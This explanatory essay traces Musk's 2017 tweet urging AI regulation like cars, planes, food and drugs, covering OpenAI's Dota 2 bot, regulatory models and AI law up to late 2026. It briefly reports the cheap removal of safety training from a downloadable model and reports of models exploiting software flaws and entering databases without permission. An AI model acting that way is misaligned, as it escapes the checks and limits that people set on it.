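# Elon Musk's 2017 tweet that AI should be regulated like cars, planes, food and drugs

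## What did Musk write in August 2017, and what prompted it?

In August 2017 Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla and SpaceX, posted a short argument about artificial intelligence on Twitter (now X). He admitted that nobody likes regulation, but wrote that "everything (cars, planes, food, drugs, etc)" posing "a danger to the public" is regulated, and concluded: "AI should be too." The wording is secure because *Elon Musk* (Segarra, 2017), a news story published the next morning, embedded the post, and other outlets carried identical copies.

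All four of Musk's examples are regulated in the strict sense, meaning that a public authority sets and enforces binding rules. Voluntary company promises and industry self-policing do not count. What he meant by "AI" is less clear, since the word covers both spam filters and machines that nobody had built. The best clue is his reply to someone on Twitter who asked how a government could regulate something a lone hacker might do in his mother's basement. Musk answered that it took "a team of the world's best AI researchers with massive computing resources", according to CleanTechnica's *Artificial Intelligence More Dangerous Than North Korea, Elon Musk Tweets*. That is close to what people now call a frontier model, one of the most capable AI models at a given time, and he does not seem to have had ordinary software in mind.

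Musk had a stake in the subject, having co-founded OpenAI in 2015. He was also its co-chair and one of its funders. OpenAI was then a nonprofit laboratory, and its goal, according to Fortune (2019), was artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning computers that match human intelligence.

### The evening of August 11

News stories put the regulation tweet on Friday, August 11, but the copies embedded in those stories are dated August 12. The Hill's *Elon Musk* (2017) has "Friday" in its first sentence and Saturday's date under every tweet. Time zones probably explain the difference. Twitter's data give post times in UTC, according to the notes to a Baselight dataset of tweets from the following week. UTC is four hours ahead of New York in August, so anything Musk posted after 8 p.m. Eastern on Friday would carry Saturday's date. Crosbie's *What OpenAI Victory in Dota 2 Means for the Future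 of eSports* places the regulation tweet on "Friday night", and Segarra's story about it appeared at 9:34 a.m. Eastern on Saturday. The correct date is therefore August 11 in American time and August 12 in UTC. Some writers used the UTC date, as in an article on the Stanford Center for Internet and Society's site that describes Musk as tweeting about North Korea "last Saturday".

A video game match prompted Musk's tweet. That Friday, a program built by OpenAI beat Dendi, a Ukrainian former world champion, two games to none at Dota 2, a team battle game with a professional circuit. They played on the main stage of The International, the game's annual championship, in Seattle.

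*People are far more likely to be killed by artificial intelligence* (Sulleyman, 2017) reports that shortly after the win, Musk told his followers that they should be concerned about AI safety if they weren't already. He called it "Vastly more risk than North Korea." The tweet included a picture of a pensive woman above the slogan "In the end the machines will win." Sulleyman noted that the poster is actually about gambling. The regulation tweet came later. In another post, Musk complained that the biggest obstacle to seeing the danger was people "so convinced of their own intelligence" that they couldn't imagine anyone outdoing them. He also boasted that OpenAI was the first to beat the world's best players in competitive eSports, which he called "Vastly more complex" than chess or Go. It is uncertain where the boast fell in the sequence, because the embedded copies of the tweets show the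 date but not the time.

That week's news gave the comparison with North Korea its force. On Tuesday President Trump threatened the country with "fire and fury" over its nuclear program, and North Korea answered with a plan to fire four missiles into the sea off Guam, a US territory in the Pacific. On Friday, the day Musk made the comparison, Trump wrote that American military options were "locked and loaded".

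### What the bot had shown

Dendi lost at a simplified version of Dota. The full game sets five players against five, and each picks from about a hundred characters with different powers. This match was one against one, both players used the character Shadow Fiend, and the first to get two kills or destroy a tower won. Crosbie had followed Dota for over a decade and had never seen such dominance over a professional, but still compared the format to baseball's home run derby. The format also suited a machine. PC Gamer's *Elon Musk heralds the future of AI* pointed out that Shadow Fiend rewards exact timing and placement, and that the bot received data such as the distance between characters directly from the game.

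OpenAI was fairly open about the bot's limits. It stressed in its announcement, *Dota 2* (2017), that the bot had learned from scratch by playing against itself, without imitating human games. Five days later, in *More on Dota 2* (2017), it added that its engineers had supplied some "coaching". They gave the bot a list of permitted equipment choices and trained its opening maneuver separately. On the Monday of the tournament, a professional called Pajkatt won a game by buying an item unusually early, and the engineers added that purchase to the list. Visitors were also allowed to play the bot by any means they liked, and in more than 1,000 games they found three kinds of trick that worked. In one, the player lured dozens of computer-controlled soldiers into chasing him around the map until the bot's tower fell.

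The speed of the bot's improvement was more striking. On July 8 it barely managed its first win over a semi-professional tester. On August 10 it beat Sumail, the top one-on-one player in the world, six games to none, and he called it unbeatable. OpenAI's explanation was that a system playing against itself produces better training data as it improves, so with enough computing power it can go from far below human level to above it. In *Emergency Post Because OpenAI Just Revealed Their Dota 2 1v1 Bot*, written the next day, the machine-learning researcher Irpan (2017) was sure the result was awesome but said only "Maybe" when considering whether it was a step forward for machine learning.

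The match is weak evidence for the tweet's claim that AI should be regulated, because a program that can play only one character in one mode of one game is no danger to the public. A worried observer could still conclude that a machine's skill in a narrow field can go from mediocre to unbeatable in about a month, which leaves a regulator little time to react. Musk may have had this in mind, though he didn't write it.

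### What Musk was planning for OpenAI

The result can't have come as a shock to Musk either, and he had helped to plan the match that prompted his warnings. In December 2024, during Musk's lawsuit against it, OpenAI (2024) published a selection of his emails and of messages about him. On June 12, 2017, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever had written to him that the team would "solve the 1v1 version of the game in 1 month." A month later another co-founder, Greg Brockman, reported after a meeting that Musk had agreed to announce the result around The International. Musk had also suggested an opponent, the best player on the winning team.

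At 9:17 that Friday evening he wrote to Brockman, Sutskever and Sam Altman, OpenAI's other leading figure, asking to meet or talk the next afternoon. "Time to make the next step for OpenAI," he told them. "This is the triggering event."

He did not spell out the step in the part of the email that OpenAI left legible. OpenAI says he meant turning the nonprofit into a business, and the surrounding messages are consistent with that. On July 13, Brockman noted that Musk thought the nonprofit form had been right early on but "may not be the right one now". On July 21, Musk forwarded a news article about China's AI ambitions as "another reason to change course", and Brockman replied with a rough plan to start a for-profit in 2018 that would make AI and hardware. By September, Musk was negotiating for a majority of the shares and writing that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company".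 His wealth manager registered a corporation for the planned business on September 15. The talks collapsed five days later, after Sutskever and Brockman objected that the structure could give Musk absolute control over AGI. Musk replied that they should either do something on their own or keep OpenAI a nonprofit, and that he would stop funding it until they committed to stay.

OpenAI chose these documents to win an argument with Musk, who tells the story differently. In a later statement, OpenAI accused him of cherry-picking from Brockman's private journal to show that he had wanted the organization to remain "essentially philanthropic". But neither side's interpretation changes the dates or the wording of the August 11 email. On the evening he asked for AI to be regulated, Musk was also pressing his own laboratory to move faster. The published messages from that summer don't mention regulation,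 but this means little because OpenAI picked them for what they showed about money and control.

A person can build AI and want it regulated without bad faith, and Musk had explained how a month earlier. He said companies have to race to build AI because a competitor that has it will crush one that doesn't, and only a regulator can slow all of them at once. By that reasoning, a laboratory head who fears the race keeps competing until somebody stops everyone. A rule slowing every team would also have suited a laboratory that Musk, a few months later, considered far behind Google.

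### The same list, a month earlier

He gave that explanation on July 15, 2017, at the summer meeting of the National Governors Association in Providence, Rhode Island. Governor Brian Sandoval of Nevada asked him whether robots would take everybody's jobs. Musk first talked about the danger AI posed to civilization, then answered the question about jobs by saying that robots would do everything better than people. e-Discovery Team's *Elon Musk Governor’s Interview* has a transcript.

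Musk told the governors that regulation normally arrives late. Bad things happen, the public protests, companies resist, and after many years the government sets up an agency. He said society could tolerate the delay because the harm fell on "certain sets of people", not society as a whole. He called AI a fundamental risk to civilization, which "car accidents, airplane crashes, faulty drugs, or bad food were not." He argued that governments therefore had to act before the harm occurred: "By the time we are reactive with AI regulation it is too late."

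Musk's August tweet cited cars, planes, food and drugs as precedents for regulating AI. In July, he had listed nearly the same things as examples of dangers that AI did not resemble.

The two statements can be reconciled, because the July speech made a second point. Musk said that being regulated was "not fun" and could be "pretty irksome", but that hardly anyone would want to abolish the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and risk manufacturers cutting corners in a bad quarter. "Hell no, that sounds terrible," he said of the idea. The regulation tweet condenses this passage, including the concession that nobody enjoys being regulated. It leaves out the speech's first point, so somebody who read only the tweet would gather that AI should be regulated in the usual way, which by Musk's own account in July means after people have died.

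The tweet is also much vaguer than Musk's July remarks about what a regulator would do. In July he had pictured officials telling every company to "pause and make sure this is safe" and letting work continue once they were convinced, which is stricter than the word "regulated" implies by itself. He also had a milder first stage in mind. When some governors questioned regulating a technology still in development, he said that government should begin by gaining "insight" into the research, as KQED's *Elon Musk Warns Governors* reported. *Elon Musk Thinks Governments Should Study Artificial Intelligence* (Korosec, 2017) was still reporting that milder request on August 4, a week before the tweet.

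Musk told the governors he was "against over regulation for sure", and before discussing AI, he asked some of them to lift state laws that stopped Tesla from selling cars directly to customers, according to AppleMagazine's *Elon Musk Talks Cars And Humanity's Fate With Governors* (2017). Morris (2017), in *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the ‘Greatest Risk We Face’*, found his call for government intervention notable partly because people sometimes linked Musk with a fiercely anti-regulation strain of Silicon Valley politics.

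### How the press reported it

In July, the call for regulation had made headlines. The headline of Ghose (2017), *Elon Musk*, urged governments to regulate AI before robots start "killing people". In August, most headlines were about North Korea instead. Segarra's was one of them, and her article paraphrased the regulation tweet in one sentence beginning "Musk also warned". The Hill, CleanTechnica and Sulleyman in the Independent all led with the comparison between AI and North Korea. HotHardware's *Elon Musk Claims Artificial Intelligence Is More Worrisome Than North Korea's Nukes* did too, and mentioned regulation in its second paragraph. Inquirer's *Artificial Inteligence is deadlier than North Korea, Elon Musk warns* described the line about cars and planes as just "a subsequent tweet". DNA India (2017) quoted the regulation tweet first, but still under a North Korea headline. The gaming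 press, which focused on the match, was a partial exception. Crosbie left North Korea out and quoted the regulation tweet near the end of his article.

Like the headlines, the replies focused mostly on the North Korea tweet and its poster. Sulleyman reported that some Twitter users told Musk a nuclear war might wipe out humanity before AI could. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society's article contrasted Musk with the law scholar Ryan Calo, who argued that nothing in the research literature of the time suggested AI could model even "the intelligence of a lower mammal in full". There was little debate that week about the regulation tweet, in which Musk asked for rules on a danger to the public and didn't mention machines winning.

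## Is the comparison with cars, planes, food and drugs a good argument?

In the tweet, Musk argues that governments should regulate AI because they regulate everything that endangers the public, and AI endangers the public.

Taken literally, the argument fails. Its two premises imply that governments already regulate AI, but Musk was complaining that they don't. If he is right that AI is dangerous and unregulated, then governments don't regulate every danger, and his first premise is false. The premises also don't support his "should", because claims about what governments do can't establish what they ought to do, a gap that David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century.

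Musk presumably meant that governments should regulate serious dangers to the public, and he listed cars, planes, food and drugs because nearly everybody already agrees that those should be regulated. Anyone who would keep the FAA then needs a reason to treat AI differently. This is a respectable argument from consistency, but it depends on AI resembling the four examples in the ways that justify regulating them. Passengers can't inspect a jet engine, its maker can save money by cutting corners, and a crash can kill people on the ground who never agreed to the risk. Frontier AI models are similar in all three respects, but it is much less clear whether an inspector would know what to test in one.

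"Everything" is an exaggeration. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no authority over cigarettes until 2009, although smoking was killing more than 400,000 Americans a year. In 2018, Musk's tunneling firm, the Boring Company, sold 20,000 flamethrowers at $500 each without needing approval from any federal agency. "It's dangerous, it's wrong," he joked to the podcaster Joe Rogan that September, according to Singju Post's transcript. Such exceptions weaken the literal premise more than the repaired one, since many people would call the long delay over cigarettes a mistake.

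The premise that AI endangers the public was harder to defend in 2017 than it is now. A week after the tweet, Finlay and Cianciolo (2017) conceded in *We Should Be as Scared of Artificial Intelligence as Elon Musk Is* that AI was not advanced enough or embedded enough in society to cause anything as bad as a nuclear war in the short term, but they worried about the long term. By November 2026, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) could report in *Trust but Verify*, published by the Carnegie Endowment, that models had found and exploited unknown software flaws and got into outside databases without permission. These incidents make the premise true of frontier models, though not of everything called AI.

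Musk thinks AI threatens civilization in a way that bad food doesn't. This view strengthens the case for regulating AI, since a greater danger deserves rules if lesser ones do. But it also weakens the case for copying the existing rules, which Congress designed for the lesser dangers.

### One model under four systems

American law regulates each of Musk's four examples differently. Suppose a company has trained a new frontier model and wants to release it on March 1.

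Under the rules for cars, it could. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration publishes safety standards, and each manufacturer tests its own vehicles and certifies that they comply. The agency buys some cars afterwards, crashes them, and can order a recall. This is self-certification. The AI company would run the official tests itself, sign a declaration and release the model on schedule. If it later found a safety defect, it would have five working days to tell the agency, and it would have to fix the defect for free. (Exhaust is stricter: a new car model needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency before anyone may sell it.)

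Under the rules for planes, the company would have missed March 1 by years. A manufacturer goes to the FAA while the aircraft is still being designed, and they agree on what evidence is needed. The manufacturer then supplies analyses, ground tests and flight tests until the FAA certifies the design, which can take five to nine years for a new airliner. The FAA must also approve the factory and each finished plane. Under similar rules, an AI developer would go to the regulator before training a model and would need separate approval for any substantial update. Unsafe planes can still be approved under this system. The FAA lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on its behalf, as it did with Boeing's 737 MAX, two of which crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

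A company needs permission to test a new drug on people, and then approval to sell it. Under the same rules, an AI company would need permission to let outsiders try its model. It would then test the model on gradually larger groups and submit the results to show that the benefits outweigh the risks for a stated use, such as writing software. The FDA aims to finish a standard review in about ten months, and the trials before it take years.

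Of the four, food mostly has the loosest rules. A factory registers with the FDA, writes a plan that identifies its hazards and how it controls them, and starts selling. Inspectors may not come for years. Some additives need approval first, and the Department of Agriculture keeps inspectors in slaughterhouses, but a new brand of soup doesn't need approval. Under similar rules, an AI company would register, keep a safety plan on file for inspectors, and release its model without waiting for approval.

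So someone who agrees with the tweet could want anything from a registration form to a decade of testing. Musk narrowed the range a little in February 2021, when he returned to Rogan's podcast. Corporate Crime Reporter's *Elon Musk Talks Auto Safety and Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* reports him saying that AI needed "a regulatory agency like the FAA" or the FDA. Those agencies run the two strict systems on his list, and he didn't mention the one that regulates the safety of cars, including Tesla's.

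All four systems are also better at catching defective products than at stopping people from misusing sound ones. A car that passes every crash test can still be used in a robbery. In his 2018 interview with Rogan, Musk predicted that the danger from AI would at first mostly be "humans using it against each other", which calls for controls on users, closer to driver's licenses or prescriptions.

### Rules that followed deaths

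In the fall of 1937 a Tennessee company, S. E. Massengill, sold a liquid form of the antibacterial drug sulfanilamide. Its chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison, and the company had checked the mixture for flavor, appearance and smell but not for toxicity. The elixir killed more than 100 people, many of them children. No law required a safety test, and the FDA could seize the bottles only because the word "elixir" on the label falsely implied that they contained alcohol. A stronger drug bill had stalled in Congress since 1933. In June 1938 Congress passed a law requiring companies to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe and wait 60 days before selling it. The agency could refuse the application during that time.

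On June 30, 1956, two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people aboard. They were flying in airspace where controllers did not keep planes apart. Congress created the Federal Aviation Agency, now the Federal Aviation Administration, in August 1958, after more collisions that year.

Cars took far longer to regulate. Henry Bliss, the first American pedestrian recorded as dying after being struck by a car, was killed in New York in 1899. Congress didn't pass the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act until 1966. By then, about 50,000 people a year were dying on the roads, and Ralph Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed* had made the industry's indifference to safety a public scandal.

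Two weeks before the tweet, Aguirre, Conn and Tegmark (2017) observed in *Should Artificial Intelligence Be Regulated?* that governments typically bring in food, drug, car and airline rules after something bad has happened. In 2018 Musk told Rogan, as he had told the governors, that rules arrive years after the harm. He added the example of seat belts, which he said the car industry resisted for more than a decade although the numbers were "extremely obvious". With AI, he argued, "You can't take 10 years from the point at which it's dangerous." He had become fatalistic by then, and said he had spent years trying to persuade people to slow AI down and regulate it, but nobody had listened.

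Musk was right that regulation followed disasters, but only partly right that it came slowly. Congress acted within a year of the Elixir Sulfanilamide poisonings and about two years after the Grand Canyon air collision. It took 67 years to act on cars, whose victims died a few at a time. Laws seem to come faster after a spectacular disaster than after scattered deaths. But if the first AI disaster is the one Musk feared, even a law passed nine months later would come too late.

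Musk could have made a better case for acting early by pointing to the early regulation of aircraft and nuclear power. The federal government began certifying aircraft designs under a 1926 law that the young aviation industry had requested because people afraid of flying wouldn't buy tickets. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required a license for civilian nuclear reactors three years before the first full-scale American nuclear power plant started up. But the bombing of Hiroshima had already shown how destructive nuclear technology could be, and there had been no comparable demonstration for AI by 2017.

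### Objections

Governor Doug Ducey of Arizona raised the obvious objection with Musk in person in July 2017. Ducey had spent much of his time in office cutting regulations, and he was surprised to hear Musk propose new ones "before we know exactly what we're dealing with". According to Singju Post's transcript of the meeting, he said that if somebody invented a colorless, odorless, explosive gas, people would demand a ban, and then there would be no natural gas.

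The history of natural gas doesn't support Ducey's argument. In March 1937, an undetected leak blew up a school in New London, Texas, killing about 300 children and teachers. Texas then required companies to add a strong smell to the gas. People kept using gas stoves, and the rule would have been just as cheap before the explosion.

Earlier in the same session, Musk had given Ducey a better example. He told the governors that regulations are "immortal" unless somebody kills them, and recalled early rules that made a person walk ahead of every automobile with a lantern. British legislators guessed badly about the danger of a new machine in 1865 and required someone to walk ahead of it with a red flag. They didn't fully drop the walker until 1896.

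Musk replied to Ducey that a new agency should first gain "insight" into what the companies were doing and write rules afterwards. Aguirre and colleagues thought this was the overlooked part of his speech. It is a good answer to the charge of regulating blindly, and Ziosi and colleagues defend California's new law on similar grounds. They argue that acting early may entrench bad policy and waiting may leave people exposed, so the state should begin by making companies produce evidence. But gathering information protects nobody in the meantime, so Musk's plan works only if the agency learns enough before the danger arrives.

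A harder problem is that there is no agreed safety test for a general-purpose system. A car has to protect a dummy when it hits a wall at a set speed, and a drug has to treat a particular disease. A frontier model may draft a contract or look for holes in a bank's software, and its developer can't list all its uses in advance. In September 2026, the Atlantic Council's *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation catch up?* described frontier AI as exposing the limits of existing tests. But Congress didn't have a finished test for drugs in 1938 either. It asked for "adequate tests by all methods reasonably applicable" and left the FDA to work out what that meant, and the modern clinical trial became a legal requirement only decades later. This precedent only partly answers the problem, because toxicologists in 1937 could have detected the elixir's danger with a few laboratory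 animals, and no comparably simple check would reveal what a frontier model might do.

Rules can also favor firms that are big enough to comply with them. The Korean news report *EU 고위험 AI 규제 2027년 12월로 미뤘지만* (송, 2026) cites an estimated cost of €29,300 a year for each high-risk AI system under European law, which is trivial for Google but a heavy expense for a company of five. Musk shared this concern, telling the governors that a small firm was like a seedling in a forest and needed more protection than a giant redwood. Lawmakers can exempt smaller firms, and the California law applies its main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. However, such a threshold can also exempt a small company that owns a dangerous model.

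Musk's answer to the objection about a hacker in his mother's basement was that advanced AI takes top researchers and massive computing resources. That is still true of training a frontier model from scratch. It is no longer a full answer, because companies now publish the weights of capable models (the numbers that make up a trained system), so a hacker with suitable hardware can download and alter a model without having to build one. *BadLlama* (Gade et al., 2023) showed that stripping the safety training from one of Meta's downloadable models cost less than $200.

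A regulator could still act before publication, while a large and identifiable company holds the model. After publication it has few options, since nobody can recall a file from a million hard drives. The car system relies on self-certification backed by recalls, so it is the worst fit on Musk's list for downloadable models. Prior approval is the best fit, but it still leaves a gap for models published abroad. Musk dismissed the fear that AI firms would flee to China by asking whether Boeing had. The comparison holds for a company selling a service to Americans, which has to obey American law wherever its offices are, but Americans can download a model from abroad without any company selling it to them.

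### An FDA for AI

Several researchers have examined whether AI could be regulated like drugs, including Carpenter, a historian of the FDA, and Ezell in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation as a system in which the government licenses a product partly or wholly on the results of required experiments, and they conclude that simply copying it would suit frontier AI badly. The product is hard to define when developers keep modifying it and other companies build on it. Some harms are so poorly understood that nobody can estimate their probability. The risks can also spread from one system or user to others, whereas an unsafe drug harms the person who takes it. Carpenter and Ezell don't reject the idea outright, and they expect better testing and experience with milder rules to remove some of the obstacles.

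*Certified Safe* (2024) is more optimistic. It proposes that the largest projects need one approval before large-scale training and another before release. That is closer to the FAA than to the FDA, because the regulator is involved before the product exists. Even so, it lists preparatory work for governments to do before applying the scheme to frontier models. It also mentions that the FDA had already authorized more than 800 medical devices that use AI. For AI inside products that an agency already regulates, part of what Musk asked for was in place before his tweet.

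More recent proposals focus on who assesses the models. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, recommends that federally funded research centers, which don't depend on AI companies for money, assess frontier models, while government agencies keep the final decision. The 737 MAX is a good argument for this independence.

### AI law in late 2026

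The European Union has gone further than any other Western government in adopting binding rules for AI. Its AI Act became law in 2024 and has required developers of general-purpose models to document them since August 2025. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties on August 2, 2026 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*). Much like the American system for cars, the EU's system lets developers release a model without permission, but the office can fine them or order them to withdraw it.

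The EU has postponed much of the rest of its AI Act. Under amendments that the European Parliament approved in June 2026, the rules for most high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, will apply from December 2027 instead of August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products from August 2028. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), who considers the Act too demanding, complained that the changes were mostly cosmetic and only gave the EU more time.

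California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, is closer to the food system. A large developer must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The rules are binding, but the company writes most of the safety standard itself. Ziosi and colleagues call the approach "trust but verify" and say the state still has to strengthen its capacity to verify. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

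The federal government has chosen voluntary review. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026) told agencies to design a framework under which developers can give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their hacking ability. The order states that it does not authorize any mandatory licensing or "preclearance". By contrast, the 1938 drug law gave the FDA 60 days to review a new drug and the power to reject it.

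Officials finished the framework by the August 1 deadline and kept it secret, according to Constantin (2026) in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, reported that it would exempt some downloadable models, which nobody can recall once they are released. Large companies have seen the rules and open-source developers mostly haven't. Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that this gives the large companies an advantage. The group Protect Democracy sued for the documents and got 132 pages with nearly everything blacked out, according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges who meets it. There are also doubts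 about the independence of the Commerce Department's AI center. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House had asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office.

Binding federal rules are still under discussion. *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (Curi, 2026) reported in September that the administration was debating an AI regulator modeled on FINRA, the industry-funded body that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision. David Sacks, an outside adviser to Trump, opposed creating any new regulator. A bipartisan draft bill from June would set national rules and temporarily override some state AI laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026).

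## How have Musk and others reused the line?

Musk repeated the argument for the next seven years, often with the same list of industries, but what he wanted the government to do kept changing.

### From robots to Tesla

On November 26, 2017, Musk replied to a Twitter post captioned "we dead" that showed a humanoid robot jumping between raised platforms. He wrote that in a few years people would need a strobe light to see the robot move, CNBC Make It (2017) reported. He also posted, "Got to regulate AI/robotics like we do food, drugs, aircraft & cars." He added that public risks "require public oversight" and that, as Inverse quoted him, getting rid of the FAA "wdn't make flying safer." He linked to Warren G's 1994 song "Regulate."

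Musk's argument is better in the November post than in the August tweet. In the tweet, he inferred what governments should do from what they already did. In the post, he stated the principle directly and no longer claimed that everything dangerous is regulated. He also left out the admission that nobody likes being regulated.

Musk repeated the admission on March 11, 2018, at South by Southwest (SXSW), a festival in Austin, Texas. "I am not normally an advocate of regulation and oversight," he said, according to MedCity News. He made an exception for AI because it was "a very serious danger to the public", and he asked for a public body with "insight and then oversight". The Irish Times calls the public body a "public party", and Engadget's *Witnessing the Church of Elon Musk* (2018) has "insight and oversight". The missing "then" matters a little because Musk had told the governors that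 an agency should study the industry before writing any rules.

This time he compared AI with nuclear warheads, which he said nobody would let just anyone build. That suggests far stricter rules than those for cars or food. He also specified which AI he meant more clearly than in the tweet. Engadget reported that he said the narrow AI of the time threatened a few jobs at most, whereas a general "superintelligence" would threaten civilization.

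Musk told Rogan that September that nobody had listened, but he made the case again in November 2019 on Lex Fridman's podcast. Global Government Forum's *Elon Musk urges governments to protect public from AI* (2019) reports that he wanted a government agency to oversee "anything related to AI". He called such an agency a "government referee". He also complained about how long tobacco companies had fought rules on smoking. His models were the FDA, the FAA and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which regulates cars. On Rogan's show in 2021, he left out the car regulator.

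On February 17, 2020, Musk responded to a critical *MIT Technology Review* story about OpenAI, whose board he had left two years earlier. "All orgs developing advanced AI should be regulated, including Tesla," he wrote in a tweet embedded in Digital Trends' *Elon Musk warns that all A.I. must be regulated, even at Tesla* (2020). The Next Web (2020) reported that when someone asked whether national governments or a global body such as the United Nations should do the regulating, he answered "both".

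He was also criticizing a laboratory he no longer influenced. A TechCrunch report reproduced in Slashdot's *Elon Musk Says All Advanced AI Development Should Be Regulated* quotes him as saying that his confidence in OpenAI's research director, Dario Amodei, was "not high" on safety. According to the same report, Musk had presented OpenAI in 2015 as an alternative to sitting on the sidelines or encouraging regulatory oversight, but by 2020 he wanted oversight of OpenAI too.

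### The referee

OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 gave Musk a much larger audience for the argument. On February 15, 2023, he told the World Government Summit in Dubai that governments must regulate AI as they do cars, aircraft and medicine. He called AI "a bigger risk" than any of them and conceded that rules might slow it down a little, according to The National (2023).

In March he signed an open letter urging AI laboratories to pause training very powerful new systems (Perrigo, 2023, *Elon Musk Signs Open Letter Urging AI Labs to Pump the Brakes*). It proposed a pause of at least six months, and a government moratorium if the laboratories wouldn't stop voluntarily. Only the moratorium would count as regulation. Musk had registered xAI in Nevada that month, and in June he said he "didn't think anyone would actually agree" to the pause (Mollman, 2023, *Elon Musk ‘didn’t think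 anyone would actually agree’ to A.I. pause*). So his signature is poor evidence that he expected a pause or was planning for one.

He gave two television interviews that April. "It's not fun to be regulated," he told Tucker Carlson of Fox News, speaking as a maker of cars and rockets, but he still called for an agency to regulate AI. National Review quoted his warning that if governments waited for a disaster, "The AI may be in control at that point." According to the Observer-Reporter, the agency he described would collect proposals from the AI industry and draft rules that the leading companies would accept. Such an agency would be weak because it would depend on the companies' consent. The FAA doesn't need Boeing's consent, and the carmakers that fought seat belts would hardly have agreed to rules requiring them.

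In the other interview, with Bill Maher on HBO, Musk gave the most careful version of his 2017 argument, because he didn't assume, as he had in the tweet, that AI is dangerous. He said that "aircraft, cars, food and drug and whatnot" had oversight, "like a referee", to stop companies from cutting corners. "If one agrees that AI is a potential risk to the public", he said, some body should oversee AI companies too, The Daily Wire reported.

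On September 13, 2023, Musk joined more than 20 technology executives and advocates at a closed Senate forum on AI. Majority Leader Chuck Schumer asked whether government should have a role in overseeing AI, and said afterwards that "every single person" raised a hand (Fortune, 2023). Musk remembered "almost everyone" doing so. He told reporters that AI needed a referee, as sports do, and that an agency like the FAA was likely at some point. He said the agency should begin with insight, then propose rules, hear the industry's objections and reach some consensus, according to Fox Business' *Musk says AI industry needs a ‘referee’*.

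Inside the room, however, Musk told senators not to worry about self-driving cars and to concentrate on what he called deeper AI, according to a person present cited in *Musk Calls for AI ‘Regulatory Structure,’ Warns Congress of Risk* (Edgerton and Wasson, 2023). Three years earlier, he had named Tesla among the companies that needed rules. The two positions are consistent only if Tesla's driving software doesn't count as advanced AI.

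That November, after the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, Musk joined the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, for a conversation on stage at Lancaster House in London. Musk said regulation "will be annoying, it's true," but "having a referee is a good thing" (Seal 2023, *Elon Musk says AI regulation ‘will be annoying’*).

### Backing a bill

On August 26, 2024, Musk endorsed California's Senate Bill 1047. The bill would have required developers of models costing more than $100 million to test them, follow a written safety protocol, keep the ability to shut them down, and report safety incidents. The legislature passed it that week, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

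Musk wrote, "This is a tough call and will make some people upset," and concluded that California should "probably" pass the bill. He said he had advocated AI regulation for over 20 years, just as society regulates "any product/technology that is a potential risk to the public", as Quartz quotes him. As in the 2017 tweet, he first admitted that the idea was unpopular and then appealed to how the law treats other dangers. The post drops the tweet's four examples and replaces "danger" with the milder "potential risk", but "any" is still an exaggeration, like "everything" in the tweet.

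The figure of 20 years is doubtful, since it would date Musk's advocacy to 2004. *Elon Musk agrees A.I. will hit people 'like an asteroid'* (Mollman, 2023) reports that Musk says he used a one-on-one meeting with Barack Obama to urge AI regulation, but Obama didn't become president until 2009. In October 2014 Musk told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology only that he was "increasingly inclined" to think there should be some regulatory oversight.

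The endorsement still carries more weight than his earlier statements because it could have hurt his own interests. Hetzner (2024), in *Elon Musk backs California’s AI safety bill, citing risk to the public*, noted that the law would probably affect Musk personally, since he had founded xAI the year before and had just opened a large computing cluster in Memphis. The investor Marc Andreessen and Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, opposed the bill.

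From 2017 to 2024, Musk consistently argued that a danger to the public justifies public oversight. At different times he supported a body to study the industry, a referee, a pause and a state bill. Some of these could follow one another, as Musk suggested when he said insight should come before rules, but they differ greatly in strictness. SB 1047 didn't require a company to get permission before releasing a model, so it was much less strict than the FAA and FDA systems he had praised in 2021.

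### Who else has quoted it

There are few traceable quotations of the tweet, and nearly all come from news reports in the days after Musk posted it. DNA India used it in August 2017 to support the claim that people should worry more about AI than about North Korea. On August 16, Inquirer quoted it as evidence that Musk wanted the government to monitor AI's progress. The same month, InvestorPlace's *AI a Bigger Threat to Humanity Than North Korea* presented it to investors as another sign of how firmly he believed AI was a threat. None of the three used it to argue for a particular rule.

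No bill, law article, book or campaign page seems to have quoted the tweet, although a quotation in print is easy to miss. People arguing about AI policy had better material in Musk's July speech to the governors. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, attacked that speech in *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2019). It quoted Musk's call for proactive regulation as a leading example of the view that a new technology must first be proven safe, and called him "completely wrong".

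ITIF would have had less to attack in the tweet than in Musk's July remarks, because it objects to regulating before there is evidence of harm. Musk demanded that in July but didn't mention it in the tweet. ITIF supports targeted rules where a product could do serious harm and other safeguards won't suffice, and it calls safety regulation of self-driving cars "completely legitimate".

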